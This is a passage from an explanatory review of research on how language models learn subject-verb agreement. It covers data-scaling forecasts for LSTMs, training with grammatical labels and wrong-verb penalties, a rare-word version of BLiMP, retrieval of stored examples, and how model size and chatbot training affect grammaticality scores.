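error rate = E₀ × (1 − r)^k, with N₀ × 2^k words

They took r from the step between 20 and 40 million words, the largest improvement after the first. On this basis, the models would need more than 10 billion tokens to match people on any construction where they still trailed, and trillions to reach 99.99% accuracy on most of them.

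The formula is very sensitive to r. As an invented example, suppose a model trained on 80 million words makes 30% errors and people make 15%. If each doubling of the text removes a tenth of the errors, the model needs about 6.6 doublings to match people, or 7.7 billion words. If each doubling removes a twentieth, it needs about 13.5 doublings, or more than 900 billion words. A forecast over so many doublings is therefore only a rough guide. The forecast for the LSTMs was also optimistic in one respect, because they had not clearly improved when the text grew from 40 to 80 million words.

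Van Schijndel and colleagues concluded that learning syntax reliably from a moderate amount of text would probably require grammatical supervision or a network with a stronger built-in preference for sentence structure. Switching to transformers did not seem to be enough. GPT (the predecessor of GPT-2), trained on a billion words, and BERT, trained on 3.3 billion, did no better than the LSTMs in seven of ten agreement tests. This comparison was rough because the transformers were scored on a slightly different test, and BERT was given only the words before the verb, although it had been trained with the words on both sides.

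### Training with grammatical labels and wrong verbs

Marvin and Linzen trained a second LSTM to predict both the next word and a grammatical label describing how each word combines with its neighbours. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from 57% to 69% across prepositional phrases and from 56% to 74% across subject relative clauses, but only from 50% to 57% across object relative clauses.

The gain across object relative clauses was small because accuracy rose for plural subjects but fell for singular ones. In sentences such as "The authors that the minister likes laugh", with a plural subject and a singular attractor, accuracy rose from 18% to 53%. In sentences such as "The author that the ministers like laughs", it fell from 51% to 30%. The labels mainly reduced the network's bias towards singular verbs. After a singular subject, a plural attractor lowered accuracy by 47 points, compared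 with 32 before.

Noji and Takamura (2020), in *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples*, trained directly on the choice between verb forms. They found the present-tense verbs in 80 million tokens of Wikipedia, generated the competing form of each and added a second penalty:

penalty = max(0, 10 − [log p(correct form) − log p(competing form)])

The penalty disappears only when the correct form is at least e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable as the competing form. In the cabinet example, the twenty-to-one preference from "keys" left "are" ahead by only 0.92, so the penalty would still be 9.08. Training would therefore keep widening the gap even after the correct form became the more probable one.

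LSTMs trained this way were nearly perfect on most of the constructions, and their perplexity rose by only about one point. High accuracy is expected, since the penalty trains the networks on exactly what the test measures. But accuracy did not fall much when the researchers left out the penalty for the verbs in the test, or for one whole construction, so the networks had generalized to verbs and constructions the penalty had not covered.

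Agreement across object relative clauses remained difficult for the LSTM. Because these clauses are rare in ordinary text, Noji and Takamura increased the number of training sentences containing them eightfold, to more than twice the number containing subject relative clauses. Accuracy improved but stayed below that for subject relative clauses. Rarity therefore explains only part of the difficulty, and the rest may come from the LSTM's design.

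Their experiment also weakens the 2019 forecast. Even without the penalty, their LSTM did much better than Marvin and Linzen's, although it had about the same number of parameters (40 million against 39 million) and learned from a similar amount of text. It had three layers instead of two, carefully tuned settings, and training text made up of separate sentences, like those in the test, instead of whole documents. Noji and Takamura did not identify which change mattered most, but a shortage of text clearly did not cause all the errors of earlier LSTMs.

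Other methods target word frequency directly. Syntactic smoothing, described in *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing*, removed a small model's overall bias towards frequent words but hardly raised its total BLiMP score. Penalizing the competing verb form is much more precise, but it needs a separate list of errors for every rule.

### The forecast and later models

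Some transformers have made fewer agreement errors than people after training on less than ten billion tokens, which is now a modest amount of text. The 410-million-parameter Pythia models of Yao and colleagues had trained on about four billion tokens by step 2,000, when their median accuracy on verb agreement after openings such as "The guard near the doctors" was 96.9%. Marvin and Linzen's human participants scored 85% on similar sentences. GPT-2, trained on about eight billion tokens, made fewer attraction errors than people in Arehalli and Linzen's comparison.

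These results show that a transformer can learn agreement well without grammatical supervision. They don't refute the forecast, which was about LSTMs and assumed that only the amount of text would change. The concern about efficiency remains, since four billion tokens is far more language than a child hears.

Good scores on agreement also no longer require a large model. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) reports that models with 125 million parameters average 95.8% across European languages on *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, which tests agreement in 101 languages with 128,321 sentence pairs. The paper describes this benchmark as fairly simple. On BLiMP, which covers a wider range of rules, *Mitigating Frequency Bias* reports a best score of 80% for models trained on 10 million words and 87% for models trained on large datasets, a gain of only about seven points from far more text.

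### Rare words in current models

BLiMP's sentences use mostly common words, so a high score might depend on familiar vocabulary. FreqBLiMP (White and Arase, September 2026) tests this by rebuilding all 67 sets of BLiMP pairs in three versions, using nouns, verbs and adjectives of different frequencies. The words in the most frequent version occur about 3 to 300 times per million words of English. Those in the rarest version occur from about once in 6 million words to once in 60 million. A typical agreement item is "A yokel that nationalizes the maskers chafes", paired with the same sentence ending in "chafe".

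One study tested seven base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been further trained as chatbots. From the most frequent to the rarest words, average log-probability per word fell by 2.58, which makes each word about 13 times less likely on average if the logarithms are natural. But accuracy in choosing the grammatical sentence fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. For Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 4 models, the loss was between 1.4 and 2.6 points. A rare word usually lowers the probability of both sentences in a pair, so most of its effect cancels out when the two are compared.

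Rare words lowered accuracy more when the correct answer depended on the properties of a particular word. In one set of passive sentences, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 65.8%, because the model needs to know whether an unfamiliar verb can take an object. The three people who checked a sample of the items also did worse with rare words. On the constructions chosen because models had this problem, the checkers' accuracy fell from 97.7% to 87.7%, and they were unable to decide twice as often.

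Accuracy on subject-verb agreement, by contrast, rose slightly with rare words, from 83.4% to 85.8%. The table shows average accuracy (%) on some of the agreement sets.

| Agreement set | Frequent words | Rarest words |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting noun in a relative clause | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| Distracting noun after a noun such as "sketch" ("a sketch of lights") | 82.2 | 85.6 |
| Subject directly before the verb, regular plurals, first set | 92.1 | 90.1 |
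| Subject directly before the verb, regular plurals, second set | 91.4 | 88.2 |

White and Arase suggest that rare words remove misleading word combinations. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has", the wrong verb "have" fits the familiar sequence "sergeants have". In the rare version, "This gamine who had homogenized most zombis has", the last noun is so unusual that "zombis have" is hardly familiar. If they are right, the word before the verb still misleads models with billions of parameters. Alternatively, the models may be less certain that "zombis" is plural, which would also weaken attraction to the wrong noun. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

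FreqBLiMP varies how rare the words are, but it does not separately vary the frequency ratio between the two forms of a verb. That ratio had the strongest effect in the BERT retraining experiment, so the good results on FreqBLiMP don't show that current models have no preference for the more common form.

The benchmark also tests how much models depend on familiar pairs of content words, such as a verb and its object. About 18% of these pairs in the frequent version never occurred in a large reference corpus of American English, compared with 86% in the rarest version. Yet average accuracy across all 67 sets fell by only 1.5 points. Familiar noun-verb pairs may help a small network learn the rule, but a large model can evidently apply it without them.

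### Retrieving examples from the training text

Smaller and older models are more sensitive to rare words. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, tested whether access to stored examples from a model's training text would help. They used GPT-2 XL and a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on 50 million words of mainly child-directed text.

For each token in the stored text, their system records the model's internal state just before the token, together with the token itself. When the model has to predict a new word, the system finds the 16 stored states closest to the current one. The tokens that followed them form a second set of probabilities, in which closer matches count for more. The final prediction is a weighted average:

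p(w) = 0.25 × p(w from stored examples) + 0.75 × p(w from the model)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives a rare but correct verb form a probability of 0.01 and the competing form 0.02, while the stored examples give them 0.10 and 0.02. If the stored examples have only a quarter of the weight, the weighted averages are still 0.0325 and 0.02, so the correct form becomes more probable than its competitor.

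The table gives percent accuracy on subject-verb agreement. In the frequent group, the nouns, verbs and other content words of a sentence occur more than 10,000 times on average, and in the rare group fewer than 1,000 times.

| Model | Frequent: alone | Frequent: with examples | Rare: alone | Rare: with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 | 91 | 90 | 60 | 76 |
| GPT-2 XL | 96 | 95 | 71 | 83 |

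The stored examples roughly halved the gap between frequent and rare words in both models. They helped most when they had the same sentence structure as the test item. Randomly chosen examples with the right structure helped more than examples with similar internal states but the wrong structure, and retrieving examples by word meaning alone mostly had no effect or lowered accuracy. So the models mainly lacked evidence about how to use rare words in a sentence, not about what they mean.

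The 25-point gap in GPT-2 XL seems to conflict with FreqBLiMP, where rare words slightly improved agreement. The models differ in size and training, but the tests were also built differently. Liu and Kim sorted existing sentences from three benchmarks by word frequency, so their rare group could also contain more of the difficult constructions. White and Arase built the same constructions at each frequency, so their test isolates the effect of frequency better. Liu and Kim also averaged frequency over all the content words in a sentence, so their result does not separate rare verbs from rare nouns. The BERT experiments did separate them and found that only verb frequency mattered.

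### What a larger model gains

Larger models have clearly improved on long and nested sentences. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes a 2022 study by Lakretz and colleagues that tested GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. The models almost always got the inner verb, "holds", right in "The keys that the man holds are for his car". But when the researchers inserted "near the cabinet" after "man", accuracy fell below chance, as it had in the Italian LSTM. People generally do better than the models on the longer version.

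Lampinen objected in 2024 that people receive instructions before such a test, while the models had received none. According to Lappin, Lampinen tested two sizes of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model, with two example sentences before each test item. The version with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people, and the one with 70 billion did better than people on almost all the nested structures. Both did better with eight examples. The examples do not change a model's weights, so the models must already have had most of what the task required.

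*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* cites the same experiments as evidence that even large models often fail on difficult grammar. Both descriptions can be true if the failures occurred mainly without examples. If so, the 2022 result showed how GPT-2 and RoBERTa continue an unfamiliar kind of sentence, not the limit of what a transformer can do.

Lappin also reports an argument by Oh and Linzen (2025) that current models outperform people on most linguistic tasks because they have perfect access to a long stretch of earlier text, whereas memory limits how much of a complex sentence people can use. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 XL still scored near the maximum after they inserted extra phrases into five kinds of test sentence.

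Other gains are less consistent. The table compares smaller and larger base models on FreqBLiMP, averaged over the three word frequencies. The yes/no column gives accuracy when White and Arase asked the model whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities of "Yes". The last column shows how much sentence-probability accuracy drops from the most frequent words to the rarest.

| Model | Accuracy by sentence probability (%) | Accuracy by yes/no question (%) | Points lost on the rarest words |
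|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 77.3 | 52.9 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.4 | 81.1 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.9 | 79.5 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.3 | 82.7 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.9 | 81.7 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.6 | 85.9 | 1.6 |

When models were tested by comparing sentence probabilities, a nine- or tenfold increase in parameters made almost no difference to accuracy, and the loss on rare words shrank in one family but grew in two. When they were tested with yes/no questions, the larger model did better in every family. The smallest Gemma model was close to chance on these questions even though its sentence probabilities were as good as the others', so part of the gain from size comes from being better at answering questions about grammar. Von der Malsburg and Padó found that, among models of up to 4 billion parameters, larger models' attraction errors were no more like people's than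 smaller models' were.

The choice of measure matters even more for models with chatbot training. The chat version of Gemma 4 31B scored 58.9% by sentence probability but 88.3% by yes/no question. Chatbot training apparently changes which sentences a model is likely to produce, so the probability of a bare sentence becomes a poorer guide to what the model has learned about grammar. The yes/no question also gave better results on agreement across relative clauses, the hardest agreement set. With that question, base models scored 82.3% on frequent words and 87.3% on the rarest, so asking about grammar did not remove the disadvantage of frequent words.
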